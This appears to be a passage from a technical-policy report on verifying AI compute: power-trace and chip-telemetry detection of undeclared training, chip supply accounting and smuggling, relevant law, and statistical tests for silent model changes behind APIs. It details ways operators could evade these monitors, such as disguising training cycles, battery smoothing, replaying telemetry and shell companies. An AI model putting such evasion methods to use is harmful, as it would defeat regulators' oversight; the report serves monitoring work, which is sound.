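Kimpson and colleagues simulated all of their power traces. Their model of training is based on published measurements of AI hardware, but nobody has tested it closely against a large site because operators keep their power records private. The researchers wrote the inference model themselves and did not check it against real measurements, so the 1% false-alarm rate applies only to simulated inference. A real site might produce many more false alarms. Anyone using the method there should set the threshold from periods when the site was certainly not training, but outsiders can seldom identify such periods.

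Sources also disagree about the frequency. Mughees and colleagues say the communication cycle in training repeats 20 to 40 times a second, far outside the range that the tracker searches. They also describe larger drops in power, to 20–25% of the maximum, when the chips synchronise or save their progress. Both accounts may be right about different parts of the work, but a utility would be wise to record power much more often than twice a second and search a wider range of frequencies.

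### What it costs to disguise training

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways an operator might disguise the cycle, at 46 settings in total. The tracker still detected at least 95% of windows at 43 of those settings. Inserting idle time between iterations hid at most 24% of windows, at a setting that more than doubled the time needed for the same amount of training.

Only extreme variation in the amount of work per iteration hid most of the windows. It keeps the chips busy, so they process as much data as before, but the model learns less from it. The researchers measured this loss by training a small model of 30 million parameters, and tested two forms of the disguise:

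| | Stronger disguise | Weaker disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 73% | 55% |
| Extra computation for the same result | 93% | 267% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 75% | 100% |
| Runs caught within a day | 87% | 100% |

The stronger disguise also adds less overhead, and careful tuning reduced that overhead to 81%. At 93% overhead, a run planned for 10,000 chips over 90 days would need either about 174 days or about 19,300 chips. The longer run gives investigators more time, and the larger one is easier to see from above. But these overhead figures come from one very small model, and nobody has measured the overhead for a large one.

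The figures for whole runs depend on combining many windows without letting false alarms accumulate. The method scores each window as 1 ÷ (2 × √p), where p is the share of training-free windows that look at least as suspicious. It multiplies the scores and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1,000. An ordinary window, with p = 0.5, multiplies the product by 0.71. A window more suspicious than all 5,000 in the comparison set multiplies it by about 35, so two in a row are enough to raise an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the method raised three false alarms.

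Metering for longer would not raise the 87% detection rate much, because this test would never catch 25 of the 200 runs under the stronger disguise. In those runs, the evidence did not build up on average.

The tracker also caught every run when the operator reduced the main training job to as little as a fifth of the site's variable load. But smaller training jobs made up most of the rest of that load in that test, so a training run hidden among much more inference might be harder to find.

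### Loads that look like training

The tracker detects a regular cycle, which workloads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers more elaborate than the tracker on five kinds of non-training load, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals, a repetitive program unrelated to AI, and a power controller switching up and down. Every classifier labelled each of the five as training at least 97% of the time. Processing prompts in bulk or running a large set of test questions might cause the same error.

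Astronomers who search for gravitational waves list the frequencies at which their own instruments produce noise and discard signals that match. A utility could keep a similar list for each data centre. But compiling it requires access to the equipment, and an operator who knew what was on the list could hide training at one of those frequencies. For an outside investigator, an alarm is therefore a reason to ask what the site was running at the time. An innocent cause, such as a scheduled batch job, should have left records.

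A battery large enough to supply the peaks and recharge in the troughs would hide the power swings of a training run, making the load look flat from outside. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this, but they note that it would not slow the computing, and that its only drawbacks would be the equipment, wear and some lost energy. Grid companies want large sites to smooth their loads anyway, so a battery is not evidence of concealment. A meter between the battery and the chips would still detect the swings, as would one on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Both meters would normally be on the operator's property, where a utility has no right to install them.

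A data centre that generates its own power may not use a utility at all, and on-site generation is becoming common for ordinary commercial reasons. According to a letter published by Senator Warren's office, seven technology companies pledged in March 2026 to build, bring or buy the generation their new data centres need. Evidence of gas turbines includes air permits, fuel deliveries and hot exhaust in thermal images, but it shows only that the site is generating power, not how its load changes from second to second.

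### Measurements inside the building

Instruments closer to the chips don't depend on the synchronised cycle of a whole site. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current when the chip updated the model's weights. The dip occurs because the update depends mostly on moving data to and from memory, which draws less current.

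Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded four kinds of disguised training, with disguises that slowed training by 28% to 69%. When trained on three kinds and tested on the fourth, the classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings for every kind except diluted LoRA, where it caught between 48% and 88%. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so its updates are short, and in the diluted version the operator mixed them with ordinary inference. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised the figure to at least 98%. They set the rule so that none of their own innocent recordings triggered it, but unfamiliar innocent workloads might.

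The main reason for caution is that every ordinary training recording contained at least one complete update. An inspector who recorded a random five seconds of a real run might not capture an update, since some runs compute for much longer than that between updates. The experiment also covered only one chip.

These results don't confirm the facility-meter simulations, because the two methods rely on different signals. A single chip doesn't have to wait for others, and Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle on one A100 changed its power draw by only about 0.4%.

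Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Using data from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them. Training spread over several chips was the easiest to detect, with a detection rate of at least 99.6% even when the disguise was new. In the hardest test, where the evader knew exactly how an earlier version of the classifier worked, the retrained classifier caught between 43% and 87% of the unfamiliar disguises.

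This study has the broadest evidence from real hardware of the three, but its method depends on readings that an operator can falsify. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could invent readings, or replay ones recorded during permitted work, and no classifier would detect it. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering. According to Kimpson and colleagues, such protection does not yet exist.

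The objection is much weaker when the developer rents its chips. A cloud company runs the underlying system and can collect the readings itself, and the customer normally can't change them. A regulator with the power to question a cloud company could therefore use this method on a developer that refuses to cooperate. If the developer owns its data centre, the regulator can't get the readings or use the current probe without the developer's consent or a legal order to enter. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a probe would probably also need continuous monitoring on site.

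Even with full access, none of these methods can identify who is using a model. Inference for a company's own engineers draws power in the same way as inference for paying customers, so power measurements can't reveal an internal deployment. They are most useful where training itself triggers a legal duty, as it does under the EU's AI Act when a model reaches 10^25 operations. Even then, they can show only that a large run is taking place, and regulators would have to estimate the operations from the number of chips and how long they run.

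### The law on thermal sensing

The leading American case is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents on the street had pointed a thermal imager at a house in Oregon and found that part of it was unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The rule applies when the government uses technology that the general public does not use to learn details of a home that it could otherwise learn only by entering.

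The *Kyllo* majority distinguished the earlier *Dow Chemical* case, about aerial photographs of a factory, partly because a factory isn't a home. A data centre isn't a home either, so a thermal image of its outdoor cooling equipment is unlikely to count as a search, particularly if anyone can buy the same image. The trade-secret rules on aerial photographs also apply to thermal images taken by private investigators.

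### The law on electricity records

Private utilities usually treat customers' usage as confidential, and many states exempt usage data held by publicly owned utilities from public-records requests. Even totals for an area can be unavailable. California, for example, allows utilities to publish the combined usage of business customers in a postcode only if it covers at least 15 customers and none accounts for more than 15% of the total. A large data centre would nearly always exceed that share, so the figure for its postcode would be withheld or merged with a neighbouring area's.

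Confidentiality is less of an obstacle for officials. In *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association* (2012), a federal appeals court ordered an Alaskan electricity cooperative to give the Drug Enforcement Administration its records on three customers, despite the cooperative's policy of keeping them private. The agency had used an administrative subpoena, which does not require a judge's prior approval. An AI regulator could do the same only if a statute gave it that power.

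More detailed data may have stronger legal protection. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court considered an Illinois city whose own utility recorded household electricity use every 15 minutes. The court held that collecting this data was a search because the data reveals what people do at home, but that the search was reasonable because the city was running a utility, not investigating crimes. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city collected data at shorter intervals or made it more easily available to the police.

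A meter that takes several readings a second, installed to look for undeclared training, differs from Naperville's meters in both frequency and purpose. A company's claim to privacy in an industrial building is weaker than a household's, and the ruling doesn't cover a private utility acting on its own initiative. But an official who asks a utility to install such a meter would be safer with a warrant or court order.

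### Mandatory energy reporting

A 2023 EU energy efficiency directive covers data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, except those that serve only defence or civil protection. Under a 2024 regulation, operators report data to a European database every year, including installed IT power and the energy used by the computing equipment. These two figures are enough to calculate the average load as a share of capacity. A site with 100 MW installed that reports 700,000 MWh for the year ran at about 80 MW, or 80% of capacity. The regulation keeps individual sites' figures confidential and provides for publishing totals, so a national authority can make this calculation but a journalist generally can't.

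The United States has no equivalent in force. In spring 2026 the EIA began voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it identified 196 companies operating data centres. The EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in an April letter that it planned a mandatory national survey. The pilots collect data on annual electricity use, but the senators also wanted hourly and peak figures, which would give much more information about a site's activity.

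On 27 November the agency proposed a yearly survey of every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, beginning in 2027. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover about 1,400 respondents and that the public can comment until 26 January 2027. The notice doesn't state whether answering would be compulsory. The agency would publish only totals, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics that also bars the use of individual answers for regulation or law enforcement. The survey would therefore improve national estimates but wouldn't give investigators evidence about any particular site.

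Other American rules would identify large sites more directly. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) that Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 1 December. The act would make the EIA add computing sites to an existing annual survey, Form 861. The article also reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal requiring utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads, including in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. The register would miss many sites that matter, because a three-month training run at California's threshold would draw only about half that much power.

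## Accounting for AI chips through sales, trade and cloud records

Every AI data centre needs chips, and chips leave sales and shipping records long before anyone switches them on. An investigator can therefore look for hidden computing capacity without finding a building or metering a power line. The investigator estimates how many AI chips exist and subtracts those with a known owner. The remainder is roughly the most that unknown owners could hold.

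### The calculation

Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's figures, which count chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million of the 20.2 million total to a named company. Chinese owners hold 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million, and a mixture of small known companies and unknown owners holds 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of this. That would leave about a million H100-equivalents unexplained, which they treat as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

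That limit of a million H100-equivalents is more than xAI, one of the leading American developers, had at the end of 2025. A training run of 10^26 operations, California's legal threshold, needs about 16,000 H100s for three months, so a million could support about 60 such runs at once. The method can therefore rule out a secret owner much larger than xAI, but not one with just enough chips to cross the threshold.

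The figures are also old, because the ownership data ran only to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. If the total has grown at the same pace, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, and the untraced 22% grew to about 9 million. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

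Subtracting one large estimate from another magnifies the errors in both. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure. Even if the total and the traced amount were each uncertain by only 10%, the remainder could be anywhere from about 2 million to 7 million, assuming the two errors were independent. If the errors moved together, the range would narrow to about 4 to 5 million. The real uncertainty is probably between these cases, because Epoch AI calculates many owners' holdings as shares of the same estimated sales.

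Bookkeeping mistakes can matter just as much. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not been subtracting Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which inflated that category by about a million H100-equivalents. The error was as large as the entire unexplained quantity in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. If they used the uncorrected data, the 3.36 million figure should be about 2.4 million.

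The calculation misses some chips because the ownership data covers only Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, lists nine smaller Chinese makers whose chips add about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Older chips matter less, since the roughly 198,000 Nvidia A100s that Chinese buyers legally acquired before October 2022 equal only about 62,000 H100s. However, Epoch AI does not deduct chips that have worn out, so the real remainder may be smaller.

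Counting chips in H100-equivalents can mislead anyone looking for an undisclosed internal deployment, because the unit is based on arithmetic speed and inference depends more on memory bandwidth. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with little arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at serving a finished model, so this count could understate the chips' inference capacity by a factor of six or more.

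### Why production is the firmest figure

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could currently build a covert factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex.

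Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output by dividing its AI revenue by the prices of its chips, and checks the result against Nvidia's own statements about shipments. It is most confident in these estimates and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips, for which there is little direct evidence.

Component supplies provide another check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database of how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the main chip designers use. An H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a designer that secretly produced a million similar chips would need five million stacks from the three suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the database counts components in the quarter when designers used them, not when they sold the finished chips, so a comparison with chip sales has to allow for the delay.

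### Following chips after the sale

Tracing a chip becomes harder after it leaves the factory. Each kind of record covers only part of the journey.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' financial filings | Revenue, and from it an estimate of units sold | Most buyers, and where the chips are |
| Customs data | Value of servers and chips moving between countries | Whether a server contains AI chips, or who will use it |
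| Server makers' shipments | The buyer and the number of servers | Where the buyer sends them next |
| Resale listings and public tenders | Restricted chips reaching a market or public institution | Private purchases and the total volume |
| Research papers and model documentation | Hardware behind a published model | Unpublished models, and hardware the developer leaves out |

Filings also record chip sales before the chips are in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a chip maker records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Weeks or months can then pass before the chips are running in a data centre.

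Customs data is most useful when two countries' records disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Exporters have a reason to hide shipments of restricted chips, but selling those chips is legal inside China, so importers there have less to fear from declaring them. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs codes don't distinguish AI chips from ordinary processors and computers, and two customs offices may record the same goods differently.

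Individual records identify specific shipments and buyers but account for much smaller amounts. The research group C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 1% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips in about six months.

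Published research is the weakest record for finding undisclosed work. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) examined the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform. Among notable laboratories, only Zhipu AI disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips, although news reports say DeepSeek and others have used them. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects about 49,000 mentions of chips in research papers in 2026, almost 11% more than in 2025, but warns that the increase doesn't mean the leading developers have become more open.

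### Two smuggling prosecutions and an unexplained gap

In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, over the diversion of Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) summarises the indictment, in which prosecutors allege that the employees arranged sales to a firm identified only as Company-1, which sent most of the servers on to China through a network of brokers. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the whole scheme involved about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

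The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, had stopped Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the public heard of the case. According to the indictment, Company-1 was buying far more servers than it could store or use. An outsider could sometimes compare a buyer's purchases with its capacity by using import records and satellite images of its data centres. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the evidence in such prosecutions also includes private messages. Investigators normally need legal powers or an insider to obtain these messages.

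The Supermicro allegations had not been proved in court when Epoch AI published its report in April, but the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of those chips as reaching China, so the dollar value in a criminal charge can greatly overstate the computing capacity that a buyer received.

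The subtraction method can be applied to a single firm, such as Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at its sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The remaining 50,000 may be in China, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not check. Epoch AI says it is possible that none were smuggled, and Megaspeed has not been convicted of anything. C4ADS traced the company's ownership through a network of owners who may have ties to China, but could not determine who ultimately controls it.

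### How much smuggling goes undetected

Epoch AI's list of alleged chip-smuggling cases adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of that total, so it depends heavily on two unproven cases. To estimate what the list misses, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of smuggling, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. It bases the 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

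The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If every allegation were true, a 25% rate would imply about 1.1 million smuggled H100-equivalents, while 80% would imply 350,000 and 10% would imply 2.8 million. Epoch AI's median estimate is 530,000, after allowing for false allegations and chips that never arrived.

It makes a second estimate from the Chinese resale market by multiplying the number of sellers by what each sells in a year. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, some with a few dozen chips and one with an order for 2,000. The median for this estimate is 700,000. The two estimates combined give 660,000 chips smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

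ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, well within that interval. This is only weak confirmation, because both estimates use many of the same news reports and build on work by the Washington think tank CNAS, which estimated smuggling in 2024. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro charges became public, so another large case could change it again.

Accounting for smuggled chips reduces the unexplained remainder. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1.12 million for China appears to leave them out. If the estimated 660,000 smuggled chips came from the category of other owners, China's total rises to about 1.8 million and that category falls from 3.36 million to 2.7 million. Given the interval around the smuggling estimate, the category could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.1 million. An investigator would then know which country the smuggled chips were in, but not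 who was using them.

Evading the records costs money. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price, and ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia won't service a large cluster of smuggled chips. A shell company is much cheaper to set up than a new supply route, and it defeats a check of only the name on the order. Sending goods through a third country defeats a check of only the first destination. Both methods work less well when an inspector visits the buyer's site and counts the servers.

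### Rented compute

A developer that rents computing power doesn't need to buy or ship any chips. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and in early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic still rented most of the chips they used. A large undeclared training run could therefore use only chips that the accounting method has already traced. Epoch AI has begun to estimate chip use separately from ownership. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers, but it estimates each company's total capacity and doesn't record particular jobs.

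Fortune (2025) describes a case first reported by the Wall Street Journal. In March 2025, engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on rented Nvidia servers and take the finished models home. The company had previously rented servers there through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian data centre asked the company to register locally instead. Chip shipment records would not have identified the Chinese company, and there would have been no large internet data transfer to detect.

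ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about a million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is the least certain part of its count. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their capacity served Chinese firms, and none would answer.

### The remote-access rule

For years American law did not treat such rentals as exports. BIS took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) announced a rule on 15 November 2026 to close this route, and it took effect four days later.

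The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

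At that size, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than five years, so any practical rental for such a run by a Chinese company would need a licence. A run of 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, would take about six months and could stay below the limit. Splitting the work between sites doesn't automatically avoid the rule, which adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. The rule also covers data centres that change customers after the chips arrive. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

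A licence application could give BIS the customer's parent company and the size of the rental, but not proof of what the customer ran. The requirement that the seller have "knowledge" also weakens the rule, because a shell company can hide the real customer. The rule does not cover an American developer that rents from an American cloud company, so it would not help a California regulator find an undeclared run in its own state.

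### Customer checks and location checks

Cloud companies already know who pays them, and a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would require American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. ChinaTalk was still calling for such a requirement in 2026. Billing records would show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, from which an investigator could calculate the most training the customer could have done. A customer could split the rental among several providers under different names, so a regulator would have to combine their records and identify the common owner.

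To counter smuggling, CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS make chip owners outside the United States prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition of importing them. For example, a chip could answer a coded challenge from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away and can't be in China. Relaying the message from elsewhere only adds delay, so the main way to cheat is to extract the secret key the chip uses to answer and put it in another device. A chip that stops replying may be broken, switched off or smuggled.

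None of this would have exposed the engineers with the hard drives, because the chips they rented were where they were supposed to be. Software that monitors a whole fleet of chips could reveal more. Nvidia announced such a service in December 2025, initially optional for data centre operators. Its readings include power use and how busy the chips are. If Nvidia requires cloud firms outside the United States to run the software, it could see when an unexpectedly large block of chips works continuously for months. If the readings are frequent enough, Nvidia could also apply a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's. An operator could still falsify the readings, and outsiders would depend on Nvidia to share them.

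### Who may see the records

US export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations that BIS issues under it. Compute Law Blog gives the maximum civil penalty per violation as $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Exporters must keep their records for five years, and BIS can subpoena those records. Officials can therefore trace a server from its maker to a foreign buyer and ask the buyer where it went.

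Export control powers don't cover ordinary domestic sales. If Nvidia sells chips to an American company for a data centre in Texas, it has no duty to tell BIS because nothing is exported. A 2023 executive order required companies to report the location and capacity of very large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A regulator interested in an American developer would need a separate legal power to obtain sales or cloud records.

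Private researchers see much less, partly because US law keeps export declarations and licence applications confidential. Cargo manifests for ships arriving in the United States are largely public, but valuable electronics often travel by air, and in *Panjiva v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2020) a federal appeals court held that the government need not release aircraft manifests. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that existing laws make detailed smuggling data difficult to collect. Researchers can still use foreign trade databases, company registers and Chinese public tenders, as C4ADS did, and court filings once prosecutors make them public.

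## Detecting a silent change in a model served through an API

Power and chip records can't show whether a provider has replaced the model behind an existing endpoint, because the same building and chips can run either model. Customers can find out by sending the service the same prompts every day and comparing the answers. A model's answers vary even when nobody has changed it, so customers have to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation.

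### What can change without notice

| What the provider changes | What customers may notice | Prompts that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through further training or a replacement model | Different style, ability or both | Almost any prompt |
| Numerical precision of the weights | Often nothing, sometimes more errors | Almost any prompt, repeated many times |
| System prompt (hidden instructions sent with every request) | Different tone, length or willingness to answer | Almost any prompt |
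| Routing between models or servers | Some answers worse than others | One prompt repeated at different hours |
| Safety filters | New refusals or blocked answers | Prompts on the filtered subject |
| Serving software and hardware | Usually nothing | Almost any prompt, repeated many times |

Quantisation lowers the precision of a model's weights by storing each one with fewer bits. This makes the model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate.

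Routing can replace a model completely. DeepSeek announced in September 2026 that from the 14th it would send every request for its V4 Pro model to the smaller V4.1 Flash, according to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026).

### The monitoring procedure

1. Choose fixed prompts and settings. Ask for a dated version of the model if the provider offers one. If requests go through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which passes them on to many providers, fix the provider too.
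2. Record a baseline over at least a week and at different hours, so that it includes ordinary variation. Save the complete responses, including the model name and token counts that the API reports.
3. Send the same prompts on a schedule, from the same location.
4. Compare the new answers with the baseline using a statistical test.
5. If the test raises an alarm, confirm it with fresh answers on another day, and if possible from a second account and location.
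6. Log the time of the last answers that matched and the first that didn't, and then check the provider's changelog.

Token counts provide another test at no extra cost. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the input token counts that providers reported with its own counts, to check that both sides added the same standard text to prompts. If the reported count for an unchanged prompt rises from 12 to 40, the provider has probably added hidden text.

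### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao and colleagues use a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a measure of how similar two answers are, which statisticians call a kernel. They count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The statistic is:

MMD = average similarity within the old answers + average similarity within the new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new answers

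If the model hasn't changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble other old ones, so the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. A change in the model makes old and new answers less alike, which raises the MMD.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour". In the baseline the model answers "blue" eight times and "red" twice. Today it answers "blue" twice and "red" eight times. With one-word answers, the kernel can be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this kind of kernel to compare which tools AI agents choose.

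Ten answers form 90 ordered pairs. In the baseline, 8 × 7 + 2 × 1 = 58 of these pairs match, a share of 0.644, and today's share is the same. Of the 100 pairs that combine a baseline answer with one of today's, 8 × 2 + 2 × 8 = 32 match, a share of 0.32. The MMD is therefore 0.644 + 0.644 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.649.

A permutation test shows whether 0.649 is large. It pools all 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates the MMD, usually thousands of times. The p-value is the share of splits that give at least the observed value. This example is small enough to check every split. Of the 184,756 possible splits, 4,252 give an MMD of 0.649 or more, so the p-value is 0.023. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm, but one with a 1% rate would not. If the answers had been seven to three and then three to seven, the p-value would be 0.18 and neither test would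 raise an alarm.

Gao and colleagues mostly set their thresholds by drawing many fresh samples from a trusted copy of the model. Someone monitoring a closed model can't do this, because the old version may no longer exist. In Gao and colleagues' checks on two models, the permutation test detected about as much as their usual method.

### How well the comparison works

In simulations with 25 prompts, ten answers to each and a 5% false-alarm rate, the median detection rate was 77.4% for models that Gao and colleagues had quantised or watermarked (given a statistical pattern that identifies their text). The rate varied greatly from one model to another:

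| Model | Watermarked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test caught every replacement of one model with an unrelated one, but only between 53% and 100% of swaps within Meta's Llama family.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, obtained much worse results with the same test. For a small quantised model, the detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. The two studies probably don't conflict, because Gao and colleagues' rates for some small models are just as low. Anyone relying on the test should first measure its detection rate on an open model similar to the suspect one.

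In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the published weights: all four of Amazon's, all four of Perplexity's, two of Groq's and one of Fireworks'. Each audit cost less than $1. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers state that they did not share the results with Together or any other provider before publication.

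The other 20 endpoints may also have been modified. To avoid false accusations, Gao and colleagues tested each endpoint against two versions of the weights at a 1% false-alarm rate, repeated the test on ten samples, and flagged the endpoint only if it failed at least half the repetitions. In simulations, this rule never caught the 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B. The same calculation can compare an endpoint with either published weights or its own answers from a month earlier.

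### Tracking log probabilities

Comparing whole answers every hour is expensive, and much of the variation in them is deliberate randomness. Log probabilities avoid that randomness because the model computes them before it picks a token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (LLM stands for large language model), built a test from a single token:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
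2. Repeat the request to build up an old set and a new set.
3. Average each token's log probability within each set. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response.
4. Take the absolute difference between the old and new average for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
5. Set the threshold with a permutation test.

If three tokens' averages moved by 0.02, 0.30 and 0.15, for example, the statistic would be 0.47 ÷ 3, or about 0.16.

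Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five open models, including some with only one step of extra training. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. Log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for MMD. Log-probability tracking could reliably detect the removal of one weight in 1,024, while MMD could do so only when half the weights were removed. Light fine-tuning with LoRA was hard for every method to detect, because one step of it changed a small model's weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning did.

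### Using a few sensitive prompts

Many APIs don't return log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes without them by using "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer.

The method uses the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely token, but if two are tied, rounding errors and server noise determine which one it picks, so the answer varies between identical requests. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model starts giving the same answer every time.

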